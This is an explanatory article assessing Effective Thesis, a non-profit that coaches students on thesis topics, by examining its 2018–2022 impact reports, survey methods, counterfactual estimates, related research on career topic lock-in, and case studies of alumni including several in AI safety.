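# Effective Thesis: its impact reports and the evidence on what its students went on to do

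## What Effective Thesis does and how many students it has reached

Effective Thesis is a small non-profit that helps university students choose thesis topics on problems it considers important, including AI safety and governance, pandemics, animal welfare and global poverty. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Effective Thesis works mostly online, charges nothing, and accepts students at every level from bachelor's to PhD. David Janku founded it in the summer of 2017 with support from the Czech EA Association.

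Between 2018 and 2022, Effective Thesis published five reports on its own work, most of them on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's public discussion site. Nearly all the public evidence on what the organisation has achieved comes from those reports, its website and a few later posts. Their figures cover different groups at different times (applicants, students who had a coaching call, newsletter subscribers), so they are not directly comparable.

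### From a list of topics to a set of programmes

The first version of the project was a website listing questions that research organisations in the EA movement wanted answered. Janku and his colleagues collected the questions from the organisations, and students could filter them by discipline. The idea was originally Jan Kulveit's. *Effective Thesis project review* (Janku and Kulveit, 2018) explains that most European universities require a thesis anyway, that students put hundreds of hours into it under a supervisor, and that many struggle to find a topic.

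After almost a year and about 1,500 hours of the team's work, 12 students were writing on topics from the list. An advertising grant from Google, worth up to $10,000 a month, had not brought in any students who wanted a topic. Janku and Kulveit mostly blamed the list. Busy research groups had little time to propose topics, so the list favoured groups that cooperated, and wild animal suffering was overrepresented. Many of the questions were too large for a master's thesis or even a doctoral one. Students also had little basis for choosing among them, since few had written a dissertation before or knew the research field well.

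In 2018 the project therefore switched to coaching, or one-to-one help with choosing a topic. After a student applied, Janku matched them with a volunteer coach, usually a researcher from the EA community, and the two typically had one call of about an hour. Janku then interviewed the student about what had changed. As the organisation grew, its own coaches took over the general guidance, and most students no longer had a call with a specialist. In 2021–22, it connected only 24% of coached students with at least one outside expert.

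That year, Effective Thesis also announced a database of possible supervisors, a newsletter of early-career research opportunities, a prize for student research, a database of PhD funding, and an online community.

Effective Thesis has since changed its services again. Its accelerator is an eight-week course that takes 3 to 8 hours a week and ends in a thesis proposal. Staff run some groups online, and "campus directors", often students themselves, run others of four to six people at their own universities. In the fellowship, a student spends two to three months, usually unpaid, on a question from a partner organisation or mentor. Recent projects have included making limits on AI computing power enforceable and finding signs of unconsciousness in farmed shrimp. One-to-one advising, which is closest to the old coaching, can be a single session or a monthly call. The published evaluations stop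 in 2022 and the fellowships began only in 2025, so the evaluations cover a rather different set of services from today's.

### The theory of change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organisation expects to achieve its goal. Effective Thesis' *Impact Evaluation* (2021) sets out its theory of change roughly as follows.

1. Reach students who are likely to become researchers anyway.
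2. Steer their thesis topics towards the problems the organisation prioritises.
3. Rely on the thesis topic to shape what they work on for the rest of their research careers.

Effective Thesis hopes that many more researchers will work on those problems, most of them in ordinary university posts, because universities have far more posts than EA organisations do. The thesis is a means to that end. Janku at first promoted the project partly on the direct usefulness of the theses, but by the time of an early 2019 discussion, Effective Thesis had given that lower priority because influencing a career seemed much more valuable and many organisations were not ready to use student work.

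The 2021 evaluation provides some evidence on the first step. It looked at applicants who were more than a year past their graduation or thesis deadline. Of those who had said when applying that they wanted to be researchers, 33% were still on track for a research career, compared with 6% of those who had said they did not. So asking students about their plans helps to find future researchers. But 40% of those who had wanted to be researchers were already off track, and the organisation could not tell what had happened to another 28%.

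The third step matters most, because if a thesis topic has little influence on later work, changing it affects little more than a few hundred hours of student research. In both 2021 and 2022, Effective Thesis supported this step with one study, *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (Jia, Wang and Szymanski, 2017).

### Does an early topic fix a career?

Jia and colleagues took papers from the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009 and selected the 14,715 authors with at least 16 papers. The society's classification codes sort physics into 67 main topics, such as superconductivity or nuclear structure. For each author they built one list of topic weights from the first eight papers (g₁) and another from the last eight (g₂), and measured the change between them as

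J = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

J is 0 when a physicist has the same mix of topics at the start and end of their career, and 1 when none of the original topics remains. Most physicists had a low J, and the share of physicists fell exponentially as J rose. Complete changes of field were very rare.

This fits the claim that researchers tend not to stray far from where they began, but it is weak support for the claim that Effective Thesis needs. The sample includes only people who published at least 16 papers in these journals, so it leaves out students who quit research and physicists who moved to another discipline after, say, five papers. The topics are also broad, so someone who switches from one superconductivity problem to another counts as unchanged, though a coach may be aiming for exactly that kind of change within a field. Finally, the starting point is a set of eight papers, which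 may extend well beyond a PhD.

The bigger problem is that we don't know what causes physicists to stay near their first topic. It may have given them skills and contacts that they would lose by moving, or a lasting personal interest may explain both their first topic and their last. Changing the topic from outside would change the career only in the first case. In the second, a student whom a coach had talked into a new topic might drift back. Jia and colleagues had no students who received advice, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. They also found that physicists return to recently studied subjects more readily than to old ones, which gradually moves them away from their first topic.

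Newer work suggests that the lock-in is weaker than it seemed. Mom, Möller and van den Besselaar (2023), in *Determinants of cognitive mobility*, followed people who took a PhD at a Dutch university between 2000 and 2005 for about 20 years. Among the medical and life scientists, the average number of topics new to the researcher rose in each career phase after the doctorate. They may have kept their old topics too, so this doesn't prove that people abandon their PhD subject. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024), which covers more than 500,000 mentees, found a similar pattern. Work on new topics accounts for little of a researcher's impact early on, but more than 20 years into a career it accounts for more than work on the mentor's main topics.

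Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, studied 239,931 mentor–mentee pairs in the biosciences. Mentees who kept more of their training topics in the first three years after graduation later published more papers in highly cited journals. Each extra tenth of topics kept was associated with about 3.7% more such papers in years 4–10 and 2.5% more in years 6–20. When the researchers measured topics and output over the same period, the association was positive over 5 years but negative over 10 and 20. These are correlations, but they suggest that keeping a training topic helps only for a while.

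Switching does have a downside, which is the best argument for getting the topic right early. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further a researcher moves from their earlier work. The penalty applies very early in careers too, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus*. However, Jia's group later found that physicists who entered a new field and stuck with it tended to write more highly cited papers than before, according to Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*.

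The most relevant figures for a service that coaches many undergraduates and master's students may be those in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026). At a large American university, 38.5% of 171,347 PhD applications were for a programme outside the applicant's previous discipline, so a bachelor's or master's subject does not settle the doctoral one. The average switch was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, on a base of 15%, and switchers who enrolled graduated at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time. A coach who sends a student into a distant field may therefore be putting the student at a disadvantage as well as offering an opportunity.

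The third step probably holds, but less strongly than Effective Thesis claims. A PhD topic likely shapes the next several years of work much more than a bachelor's topic does. Effective Thesis partly recognised this in its report on 2019, where it called the PhD a "lock-in point" in many disciplines and considered concentrating on it. None of these studies followed people who changed topic on someone's advice.

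### The reports and what they count

The five reports cover uneven periods, and only two of them say how many applicants went through the whole coaching process.

| Report | Period | Coaching applications | Students who went through the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Mid-2017 to May 2018 | None yet (topic list) | 12 working on listed topics |
| Early 2019 | August 2018 to January 2019 | 111 in five months | About a third |
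| Report on 2019, posted 2020 | Calendar 2019 | 173 | 67 |
| July 2021 | Mid-2020 to mid-2021 | 174 (for 2020) | No separate count |
| 2022 | June 2021 to June 2022 | 294 | No separate count |

Of the 173 people who applied in 2019, 67 (39%) used the coaching advice and gave an interview afterwards. Janku either could not help another 92 or judged their applications to be of very low quality, and the remaining 14 stopped replying. In the first five months of coaching, about a third of applicants had fallen into each of these three groups.

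The number of applications barely moved in 2020, which Effective Thesis put down to internal changes and very little outreach. It then rose quickly. In Effective Thesis' *Activities and Impact Evaluation*, the 2022 report, the headline figure is 501 unique applicants to all services, a 188% increase on 2020. That percentage only works if the 2020 figure is 174, which counts applications for coaching alone. Comparing coaching with coaching gives 294 against 174, a rise of 69%. The rest of the apparent growth came from people who signed up for things that had not existed in 2020, such as the newsletter, which had 293 subscribers by then. (The 2022 report also dates the 174 applications to June 2020–June 2021 in one place, where the 2021 evaluation has them in calendar 2020.)

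Effective Thesis planned to repeat the 2022 evaluation every 12 months. No later evaluation appears to be public, although Effective Thesis still tells students in its privacy policy that their anonymised data may appear in impact reports. The only recent public result is in an advertisement for the autumn accelerator, where Effective Thesis reports that the previous cohort gave the programme 9.5 out of 10 for likelihood to recommend. It does not give the number of respondents.

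### The later totals

The figures given after 2022 are round numbers. In late 2024 Joel, who had directed the organisation until that August, wrote in an appeal for donations on the EA Forum that it had given one-to-one guidance to over 500 students, had more than 750 in its online communities, and had influenced at least 200 theses through its resources and coaching. By November 2026 Effective Thesis' *our mission* page listed "2000+" students supported and "500+" coached.

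The coaching total of "500+" is believable. Effective Thesis had received about 500 applications by July 2021 and 294 more in 2021–22, or roughly 800 by the middle of 2022. If 39% of those applicants went through the coaching process, as in 2019, that makes a little over 300 students, and another 200 in the next two and a half years is plausible. Oddly, the figure was still "500+" two years later, so either one-to-one work slowed sharply or nobody updated the number.

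"Supported" is a much looser word. An earlier version of the page, Effective Thesis' *Our Mission*, describes the 2,000 as students "across all services", which could include anyone who joined the online community or subscribed to the newsletter. An even older page gave the number "supported" as "500+". It also listed "30+" countries where students' research "has been implemented", which later became "has been disseminated" and then just "reached". Applicants in 2019 alone came from 34 countries, so "reached" is easy to believe, but "implemented" would need evidence. Outside sources don't help. Editors of the EA Forum wiki kept updating the date on a claim that Effective Thesis had advised "over 40" students, as late as July 2022, without changing the number.

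All of these totals count people who came into contact with Effective Thesis, so a student who had a call and then wrote the thesis she had always planned counts the same as one who changed field. The quantity of interest is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. Even the figure of 200 influenced theses does not measure this, because Joel did not define "influenced" and a student might well have found the same topic through a supervisor or a friend.

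### Who applied

That likelihood depends a lot on who the students are. In 2021–22 about 60% of users were already considerably engaged with EA when they applied, which for Effective Thesis meant having spent significant time on its ideas and community. About a third had little or no engagement. The organisation concluded that it was mainly an internal service for the EA community, though it had hoped to draw more newcomers to coaching and the newsletter.

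Effective Thesis was partly responsible for this. Its first-year advertising had targeted people outside EA and failed, so in 2018 Janku began promoting coaching through EA conferences, student groups and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Applicants in the following months split about evenly among people very involved in EA, moderately involved, and unfamiliar with it. At that point he thought community members benefited most from coaching. A year later he suspected the opposite, because people deeply involved in EA could often get similar advice from people they knew, which would make the counterfactual impact of coaching on them smaller.

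That reasoning seems right, but it is hard to act on, because the students least likely to find this advice elsewhere were also more likely to leave before getting any. Among applicants who rated their prior knowledge of EA at zero, 47% dropped out before the first call, compared with 26% of all applicants.

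## What students said in surveys and interviews

Effective Thesis measured its effects by asking the students who stayed, so its evidence mostly leaves out those who dropped out before the first call. It asked students what had changed in their research focus and how likely they would have been to make the same change if the organisation did not exist (Effective Thesis, 2021). A student who puts that chance at 30% is crediting Effective Thesis with the other 70%. Most of the reports' claims about counterfactual impact rest on these self-estimates.

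### How the questions worked

After Janku's early interviews, Effective Thesis switched to sending students two forms. It sent the first in the month after a student's thesis deadline or graduation and the second 12 months after that date, often almost two years after the student had applied. In 2022 it sent a single survey to everyone who had used one of its services in the past year and to earlier applicants whose theses were due in that period.

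Janku published his interview questions with notes on their flaws. The Effective Thesis list starts with practical matters, such as whether the coach had suggested specific topics or only supplied reading for a topic the student already planned to work on. Janku then asked students to rate the usefulness of the coaching and the impact of the topic out of 10. After each rating, he asked why it was, for example, an 8 and not a 6 or a 10.

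The impact rating did not work well. One student said he would always rate his topic 9, because if he knew of a better one he would switch to it and rate that one 9. Another pointed out that any thesis deserves a 1 compared with everything else happening in the world.

The counterfactual question asked how likely the student had been to choose "that high impact topic" before finding Effective Thesis. Janku noted that the answer depends partly on what the coaching did and partly on how good the student thinks the topic is. Students who consider their topic unimportant will tend to say they would have chosen something like it anyway. He wasn't sure this was a problem, since a low-impact topic is a failure for Effective Thesis no matter who thought of it. That is a fair way to score the service, but the resulting percentage mixes the student's opinion of the topic with the effect of the coaching,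 and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

The word "before" is also a problem. A student with no plan before coaching could truthfully answer that the chance was close to zero, even if a supervisor would have suggested the same topic a month later. The question on later forms was about a world without Effective Thesis, which is the right comparison but harder to imagine.

### The answers up to 2021

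| Round | Group | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, August 2018 to January 2019 | 111 applicants | About 37 | About a third |
| Interviews, 2019 | 173 applicants | 67 | 39% |
| Deadline form, up to mid-2021 | About 104 forms | 44 | 42% |
| Long-term form, up to mid-2021 | About 100 forms | 15 | 15% |
| Survey, mid-2022 | 549 people | 97 | 18% |

In the first round, Effective Thesis reported an average usefulness of 7.3 out of 10 and about 50% counterfactual impact on students' decisions about their studies, research or careers. A third of the students mainly valued advice on a general research direction, a third academic career advice, and a third help with a topic they had thought of themselves. The biggest obstacle to counterfactual impact was that coaches did not suggest specific enough topics. The scores are decent, but they may be inflated because students gave them while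 talking to the founder, who had just found them a free coach.

The report on 2019 gives no averages. Effective Thesis wrote only that students valued similar things as before, and that more of them valued help with finding a specific topic. But so many named something else that Janku doubted whether topic choice was the main thing students needed.

The 2021 results are more useful because they come from students who had reached their thesis deadline. Of the 44 who replied, about 15 named topic choice as the main value. Roughly 8 of those 15 put the chance that they would have changed direction anyway at 40% or lower. If all 15 were right about their own chances, coaching caused about 5 to 12 changes of direction (8 students with a 60–100% chance that coaching made the difference, and 7 with a chance of up to 60%). This is out of about 104 people over the project's first four years, and doesn't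 count any changes among those who didn't reply.

The other two-thirds got something else from the service, such as an introduction to a supervisor or help refining their own idea. About 20% of students said contacts with relevant people were the main thing they would not have got otherwise.

The long-term form matters most for the theory of change. Of the 15 people who returned it, 12 answered the question about influence. Four of those 12 attributed more than half of the influence on a change in their career path to Effective Thesis. Effective Thesis acknowledged that this was too little data to draw conclusions from, but still took it as a sign of some longer-term influence. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

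Effective Thesis then decided to focus its long-term follow-up on students it had already found some impact on, using personal emails and calls. This probably gets more replies and better stories. But later results would come from students chosen because they had been helped, so those results could not show how common lasting effects are.

### The 2022 survey, service by service

The 97 people who replied in 2022 included 72 coaching applicants, 47 newsletter subscribers, 37 members of the online community and 25 users of the supervisor database. These groups overlap heavily because many people used several services. Only 32 of the coaching applicants had submitted a thesis, so the other 40 were judging help with a project they had not finished.

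Coaching students rated career advice and new contacts above help with refining or choosing a topic. This surprised Effective Thesis, and it fits poorly with the organisation's plan to change careers by changing thesis topics. Coaching could still change careers, because a useful contact could redirect a career just as well as a new topic. But the physics data on how far researchers drift from their first topic is not relevant to that mechanism. The counterfactual results for coaching cover only the students who had called Effective Thesis very helpful, so they are weak evidence about the average student.

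The supervisor database rarely helped users find a supervisor. Two of the 25 users found someone through it, one a PhD supervisor and the other a mentor for something other than a thesis. Even among users who had found Effective Thesis very helpful, the counterfactual value for finding a supervisor was low. Organisers of research fellowships had more success, reporting that the database had helped them find 5% to 30% of the mentors they needed.

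Oddly, users of the supervisor database gave their highest ratings to career advice and a wider network, just as the coaching students did. Effective Thesis suggested that the guidance it sends with the database might count as career advice, or that these users were thinking of other services they had used. The second explanation looks more likely because community members also named career advice and a wider network as the main things they would not have got elsewhere, yet most of them had made no new connections on the platform. People seem to have been rating Effective Thesis as a whole, whichever service the question was about.

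Eight respondents had applied for funding listed in the funding database, and most of them thought they would have heard of it anyway. Here Effective Thesis also did something better than a survey and asked the funders. At least 7 applicants had learnt of the funding from its website, and 3 of them received money. These are small numbers, but they don't depend on which students felt like filling in a form. (They do still leave open whether the 7 would have found the funding some other way.)

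The newsletter had the best results. About half of the 47 subscribers who replied had used an opportunity listed in it, and some had won a fellowship place, a grant or a job as a result. Of the respondents, 67% had heard of most of the listed opportunities nowhere else. This is more believable than the other counterfactual answers because subscribers only had to remember whether they had seen an advertisement elsewhere, not imagine how their lives would otherwise have gone. Some would presumably have come across the same advertisement later, so 67% is probably a bit high.

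The survey apparently did not ask about harm, since Effective Thesis planned to add a direct question on negative effects to its next evaluation form. A student who entered an unsuitable field because of bad advice could give a low score for helpfulness, but the results would not show that the student was worse off.

### What "counterfactually 40 %" means

The report on 2019 included a law student writing about Chinese data-protection policy. He credited Effective Thesis with getting him involved in EA and helping him choose his topic, "(counterfactually 40 %)". A reader asked under the post whether this meant a 40% chance that he would have chosen the same topic anyway, a 40% chance that he would have heard about EA anyway, or something else, but no reply appears there.

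The first reading gives Effective Thesis 60% of the credit for the topic, while another natural reading gives it 40%. Other students' estimates in the same report don't show which reading is right, because a large effect could appear as either a low or a high percentage. An environmental scientist saw a 30% chance that he would have ended up doing similarly impactful work without Effective Thesis, while a mathematician saw an 80% chance that she would have stayed in pure mathematics. The early 2019 average of "about 50%" gives the same result under either reading.

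The long-term form adds a third quantity, the share of the influence on a decision that a student attributes to Effective Thesis. A student might put this at 60% for a career change they would have made anyway, but a year later and with more help from a supervisor.

Even a clear percentage of credit is hard to add to the percentages other organisations claim. Suppose a student moves into AI safety after an Effective Thesis coaching call, a conference and a talk with a friend, and would not have done so without all three. Effective Thesis and the conference organisers can then each claim 100% of the credit for the same change. If any one of the three would have been enough, neither can claim any credit. Effective Thesis risks this kind of miscounting because many of its users were already involved in EA.

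Janku was aware of part of this problem. When a reader of the early 2019 report was surprised at how many students had valued things that professors and career offices also offer, he suggested that students might have got equally good advice from those people but credited Effective Thesis because they heard it there first. So in his overall estimates he usually marked down cases in which the main benefit was career advice or help with the student's own topic. He did not publish the size of this reduction, so readers can't judge whether it was reasonable. By the same rule, the 2022 coaching results should be marked down more than the earlier ones, since career advice was among the things students valued most.

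### Who replies

In 2021 Janku assumed that mostly the happier and more engaged students had filled in the form, and warned against extrapolating from them to everyone else. He also guessed that there was little impact among those who had not replied, so the replies should cover most of it. This is a cautious way to treat missing answers, and it makes the 8 people a rough minimum as far as non-response goes, but they may have overestimated the help they got. Janku also noted that even some of the best cases had ignored the long-term form, so a missing reply doesn't always mean there was no impact.

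In 2022 Effective Thesis tried to adjust for this by calculating an "engaged response rate", the share of engaged users who replied to the survey. It counted as engaged the coaching applicants it had connected with an outside expert, newsletter subscribers who had recently opened a link, and community members who had posted. Their response rate was 21.6%, compared with an unadjusted rate of 18%, so active users were only slightly more likely to reply. This is mildly reassuring, but engaged users may still have been dissatisfied, and a student who thought talking to an expert was a waste of time has little reason to fill in a survey about it.

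### Can people judge what would have happened?

Even if every student replied and none gave an answer just to be polite, the method would still work only if they knew what they would have done otherwise. Researchers have tested whether people know this in a few other settings, where a randomised experiment provided the right answer.

*Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) compared participants' judgements of three American employment programmes with estimates of each programme's impact from randomised experiments. In two of the programmes, the judgements had essentially no relationship to the estimated impact. In the third there was a modest positive relationship, mostly among older participants, which the researchers suspect was due to better wording of the question. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, by the same researchers, found that participants'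 judgements of the job-training programme were related to how intensive the service was, how well people were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the programme. A student who had a long coaching call and then got into a good PhD programme might credit the call in the same way.

In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) asked a question much closer to the one Effective Thesis uses. Winners of a business plan competition, who had received $50,000 on average, estimated how likely they would have been to run a firm if they had not won, and how large it would have been. They overestimated how much winning had helped with both. Their answers also did not show which groups of participants had benefited most, which is a concern because Effective Thesis uses such answers to identify the students it influenced most.

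In a trial of cash grants and training for young people in Africa, however, Jakiela and her colleagues found that participants had "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the programmes affected their choice of occupation. Choosing a thesis topic is a similarly concrete decision, so students may be better at judging how Effective Thesis affected their choice than the employment studies suggest. They are probably much worse at guessing how their careers would have gone without its help.

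### Randomised trials of similar advice

Animal Advocacy Careers, a non-profit that helps people find effective work for animals, has come closest to properly testing coaching. It ran two randomised trials, one of a one-hour advising call and one of an online course lasting about nine weeks. Half of the applicants to each service got an invitation, and the other half, the control group, got an apology instead. Of 134 applicants for a call, 68 were invited and 62 had the call. Of 321 applicants for the course, 161 were invited, 120 completed at least a tenth of it and 42 finished it.

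Six months after applying, both groups filled in a survey on their attitudes, career plans, career-related actions and expected impact. People invited to a call were around 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to report a new role that they thought could help animals. Their ratings of their own expected impact also rose more, by the equivalent of a quarter of them moving up one step on the scale. People invited to the course were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to report small changes to their long-term career plans. Attitudes did not change noticeably in either trial. Animal Advocacy Careers had predicted better results but took these as tentative evidence that both services work.

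The evidence may be weaker than even "tentative" suggests. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the EA movement, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. A trial with 134 people is too small to reliably detect a difference of one in ten. David Reinstein, who had given feedback on the studies, commented on the results that he was not sure the services had had any effect. He made the more basic objection that the groups may no longer have been comparable by the second survey. More people in the control groups than in the invited groups had failed to complete it, and the people who remained in the two groups differed in ways that the services could not have caused. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can become less so if different kinds of people drop out of each.

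Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. This avoids the problems of missing replies and of participants answering to please their adviser, and the organisation found the results promising. But judging which jobs are better for animals is subjective, and a year is a short time for a career change. Reinstein thought the LinkedIn check was the part most worth continuing, with an outside rater who does not know who received the service.

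## Students presented as successes, including those in AI safety

No trial of Effective Thesis' own coaching appears to be public, and few students answered its surveys, so its reports rely heavily on the stories of individual students. Effective Thesis called them "high-impact cases" in its 2022 report and "best case studies" in earlier ones.

This approach goes back to early 2019, when Janku estimated the project's effect on each student he had interviewed, based on how good the change in the student's plans was and how much of it the coaching had caused. After plotting the results, he judged that impact was probably distributed log-normally, with most values small and a few very large. A handful of students would then account for most of the project's impact. In its report on 2019, Effective Thesis described this as an assumption and concluded that summaries of the best stories should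 be a good proxy for its impact. It repeated the argument in 2021 and 2022.

The assumption is plausible, since some researchers achieve far more than others, but Janku's plot is weak evidence for it. The plot covered only about 37 students, none of them more than a few months past their coaching, and both inputs were his own judgements. If he multiplied the two, the result would have been skewed even if neither had any outliers. For example, if students' scores on each input were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and were unrelated, the top fifth of students would have about half of the total impact.

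Janku did not expect the service to produce many star researchers. He thought it might suit a somewhat larger group of very good researchers, who would work on parts of problems that others had defined. If he was right, the impact is spread across more students, and a short list of cases misses more of it.

Even if a few people account for most of the impact, they may not be on the list. In 2022 Effective Thesis acknowledged that it could not track people who used its website without getting in touch, and one of them could have had more impact than the whole bottom half of the list. Karolina Sarek, for example, found Charity Science Health through the site and later co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities.

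### How staff choose the cases

Staff choose the cases based on how much Effective Thesis influenced the student and how promising the student's path looks. One sign of influence is a high counterfactual value in the survey. Staff judge promise by the importance of the topic and the student's apparent fit for research.

For the 2022 list, staff looked for candidates in three places:

- survey replies from people who reported a large counterfactual benefit
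- personal contacts who told staff that Effective Thesis had significantly influenced them
- lists of prize-winners, fellows and grant recipients, which staff checked against their own database before asking the people they recognised how much Effective Thesis had helped

Searching lists of winners favours people who were already succeeding. If two students apply for a fellowship they saw in the newsletter and only one gets in, staff will find her on the list of fellows and ask about her story, but they will hear about the other only if he fills in the survey or knows them. People who are doing well may also credit a programme more generously, as Smith and colleagues found among participants in job training.

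Effective Thesis reported putting "a bit more effort" in 2022 into finding people with a public success such as an award. To keep the standard constant, several team members compared the new cases with the previous year's and marked any that seemed worse. This is a sensible check against adding weaker cases, but it does not address the bias towards people who succeeded. The checkers also worked for the organisation whose impact they were judging.

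Staff also leave people off the list of long-term cases if they have since moved to a different cause or an irrelevant career, or if they report very small effects. That is reasonable for a list of successes, but readers cannot tell from the stories how often an apparent success did not last.

The 2021 evaluation compares the 36 best cases at the time with applicants in general, and it suggests that staff were not simply picking students with the best credentials. About 25% of the cases attended a top-100 university, compared with 27% of all applicants. The groups differed much more in prior involvement in effective altruism (EA). None of the 36 was new to EA, compared with 19% of all applicants. Effective Thesis suggested that changing career direction may require some existing commitment to EA principles. Staff may also have found it easier to recognise promise in people who already shared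 their priorities.

A year after their thesis deadline or graduation, 30% of the best cases were still on track for a research career, compared with 18% of all applicants. Effective Thesis took this as a sign that its targeting was somewhat effective, but the difference may just reflect how much more closely staff had followed the best cases. Staff did not know what had become of 55% of all applicants, compared with 20% of the best cases. Among people whose path they did know, about 38% of the best cases and 40% of all applicants were on track.

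### Students who went into AI safety

The earliest AI cases are two students who used the original topic list, had finished theses on AI safety by May 2018, and were looking for jobs in the field. Janku and Kulveit interviewed them and concluded that the project had shown the students that such a thesis was possible and had helped them find specific problems to work on. Janku and Kulveit did not describe the students' earlier plans, and they found it difficult to judge how much the theses had influenced the students' career plans, because both students had also consulted 80,000 Hours and been in contact with other EA organisations.

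A mathematics student who applied in 2018 had already decided to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but he couldn't find a relevant supervisor at his university. Effective Thesis connected him with a coach, who became his supervisor. He pursued his chosen topic, co-authored a paper on alignment with the coach's guidance, and was applying for PhD programmes when Effective Thesis reported on him. The help looks valuable because he might otherwise have had to write about something else. But the report gives no estimate of how likely that was, and he would probably have kept aiming for AI safety either way.

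The 2022 report includes a master's student in mathematical logic and computer science who was already interested in alignment before coaching. The student felt that Effective Thesis had encouraged them to pursue alignment by showing them a supportive community. At their coach's suggestion, they applied to PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings ideas from other sciences into AI safety, and got in. They rated Effective Thesis 10 out of 10 for helping them find research opportunities, and estimated an 80% chance that they would not have got this help elsewhere.

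That 80% refers to help with finding opportunities in general, so it doesn't measure the chance that the student would have missed PIBBSS, let alone the chance that they would have left alignment. The student was already interested in the subject and held a scholarship that goes to the top 0.5% of German students, so they could well have heard about PIBBSS or a similar programme from somebody else.

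Stephen Casper is probably the most prominent AI researcher among the alumni. He contacted Effective Thesis while working on his undergraduate thesis on adversarial reinforcement learning, in which one AI agent learns behaviour that makes another fail. In an interview with Effective Thesis, he recalled that he was already interested in attacks on AI systems and in making the systems robust and interpretable. He had chosen the topic partly as a follow-up to earlier AI safety research. Effective Thesis helped him most by introducing him to a few people whom he could later ask for comments on his ideas and drafts.

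Casper went on to a PhD at MIT and a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute. He is now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School and a writer for the International AI Safety Report. If a few people account for most of Effective Thesis' impact, he is an obvious candidate to be one of them, and it matters a lot whether the organisation deserves 1% or 20% of the credit for his career. He gave no figure in the interview, but his account suggests that its share is towards the low end of that range.

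Tao Burga wrote his undergraduate thesis at Brown University on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. *AI-nuclear integration*, his summary of the thesis, describes an experiment in which 113 people judged simulated nuclear crises. Some received risk assessments that they believed came from an AI system. In the final scenario, this system recommended a nuclear strike although the other warning data did not look alarming. Of the people who had seen only reliable advice from it until then, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI advice and 9.1% of those who had seen the system fail earlier.

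Burga thanks Effective Thesis for connecting him with experts in nuclear security. This is good evidence that the introductions were useful, because he wasn't answering a question from the organisation, as he would have been in a survey. It is less clear how much they shaped the thesis. Burga credits another adviser, Herbert Lin, with proposing that he look at human trust in AI, and doesn't mention whether Effective Thesis had introduced the two. In a comment under the summary, Effective Thesis called the work "groundbreaking" and said it was proud to have supported him.

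He also had other routes into the field. According to his staff profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS's *Tao Burga*), he co-led the AI Safety Team at Brown and helped run an AI policy course there. The institute hired him to work on compute governance, the oversight of the computing power that AI needs. According to IFP's *Tao Burga*, he now works on AI policy and export controls at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. These profiles show that he stayed in AI policy, but neither mentions Effective Thesis.

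An older Effective Thesis page of success stories lists other AI theses with little beyond their titles. They include Lara Lawniczak's sociology thesis on whether universal values could guide AI alignment, Brandon Perry's on the international governance of AI, and Jia Yuan's on autonomous weapons. These could be better examples of changed topics than the technical theses, because students of sociology and political science have many other subjects to choose from. But the page has no information on what the students had planned before or what help they received.

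The current series of impact stories is no more informative about causes. Effective Thesis hopes the stories of these "brilliant students" will inspire others, but does not explain how it chose them. The only story about AI appears to be *Renske Therese van Vroonhoven*. Van Vroonhoven, a philosophy student at Cambridge, spent a 12-week programme turning a vague idea into a paper on how AI models may narrow what counts as knowledge. She most valued the programme's community and structure. She then got a job at the Odyssean Institute, which she found through the 80,000 Hours job board. She thinks being more open about her work, as the programme had encouraged, helped her find it.

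Casper and the two alignment students were already heading for AI safety when Effective Thesis helped them, and Burga may have been too. This isn't surprising, since the service's users mostly come from the EA community, where AI safety is a well-known priority. The four got a supervisor, a tip about a fellowship, or people to talk to. Such help can make a researcher better or faster, and the mathematics student might have been stuck without it. But the theory of change is mainly about a different benefit, steering students into new fields.

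The AI stories may not be typical in this respect. Half of the students in the 36 best cases in 2021 mentioned an effect on their thesis topic, 39% mentioned connections, and 22% mentioned internships or other opportunities.

### Clearer changes of direction

The report on 2019 contains two stories in which the student changed course. One is about the environmental scientist who estimated a 30% chance that he would have done similarly impactful work without Effective Thesis. He was already a PhD student with two published papers when he applied. He went on to work with ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and expected to do so for two years on a postdoc funded by his university.

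Even in this case, the student wanted to change direction before Effective Thesis helped him. He had concluded from reading 80,000 Hours and other EA material that his PhD research was not very important, and Effective Thesis then pointed him to ALLFED. He thought he might have come across ALLFED anyway but was fairly sure he would not have contacted them.

The other was the mathematician who estimated an 80% chance that she would otherwise have stayed in pure mathematics. She had an honours degree from the University of Sydney, with an average mark of 96.6 out of 100. During coaching she tried out AI safety research and talked to people in global priorities research, which uses economics and philosophy to study which problems deserve the most attention. She preferred global priorities research and decided to study economics as a postgraduate to get into it.

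Her explanation of the change is convincing because it is specific. She said that leaving mathematics took "quite a big push", and that she would not have made the decision if coaching had not forced her to spend a lot of time thinking about her options. But she had only recently made the decision when Effective Thesis reported it, and there is no published follow-up on whether she stayed with it.

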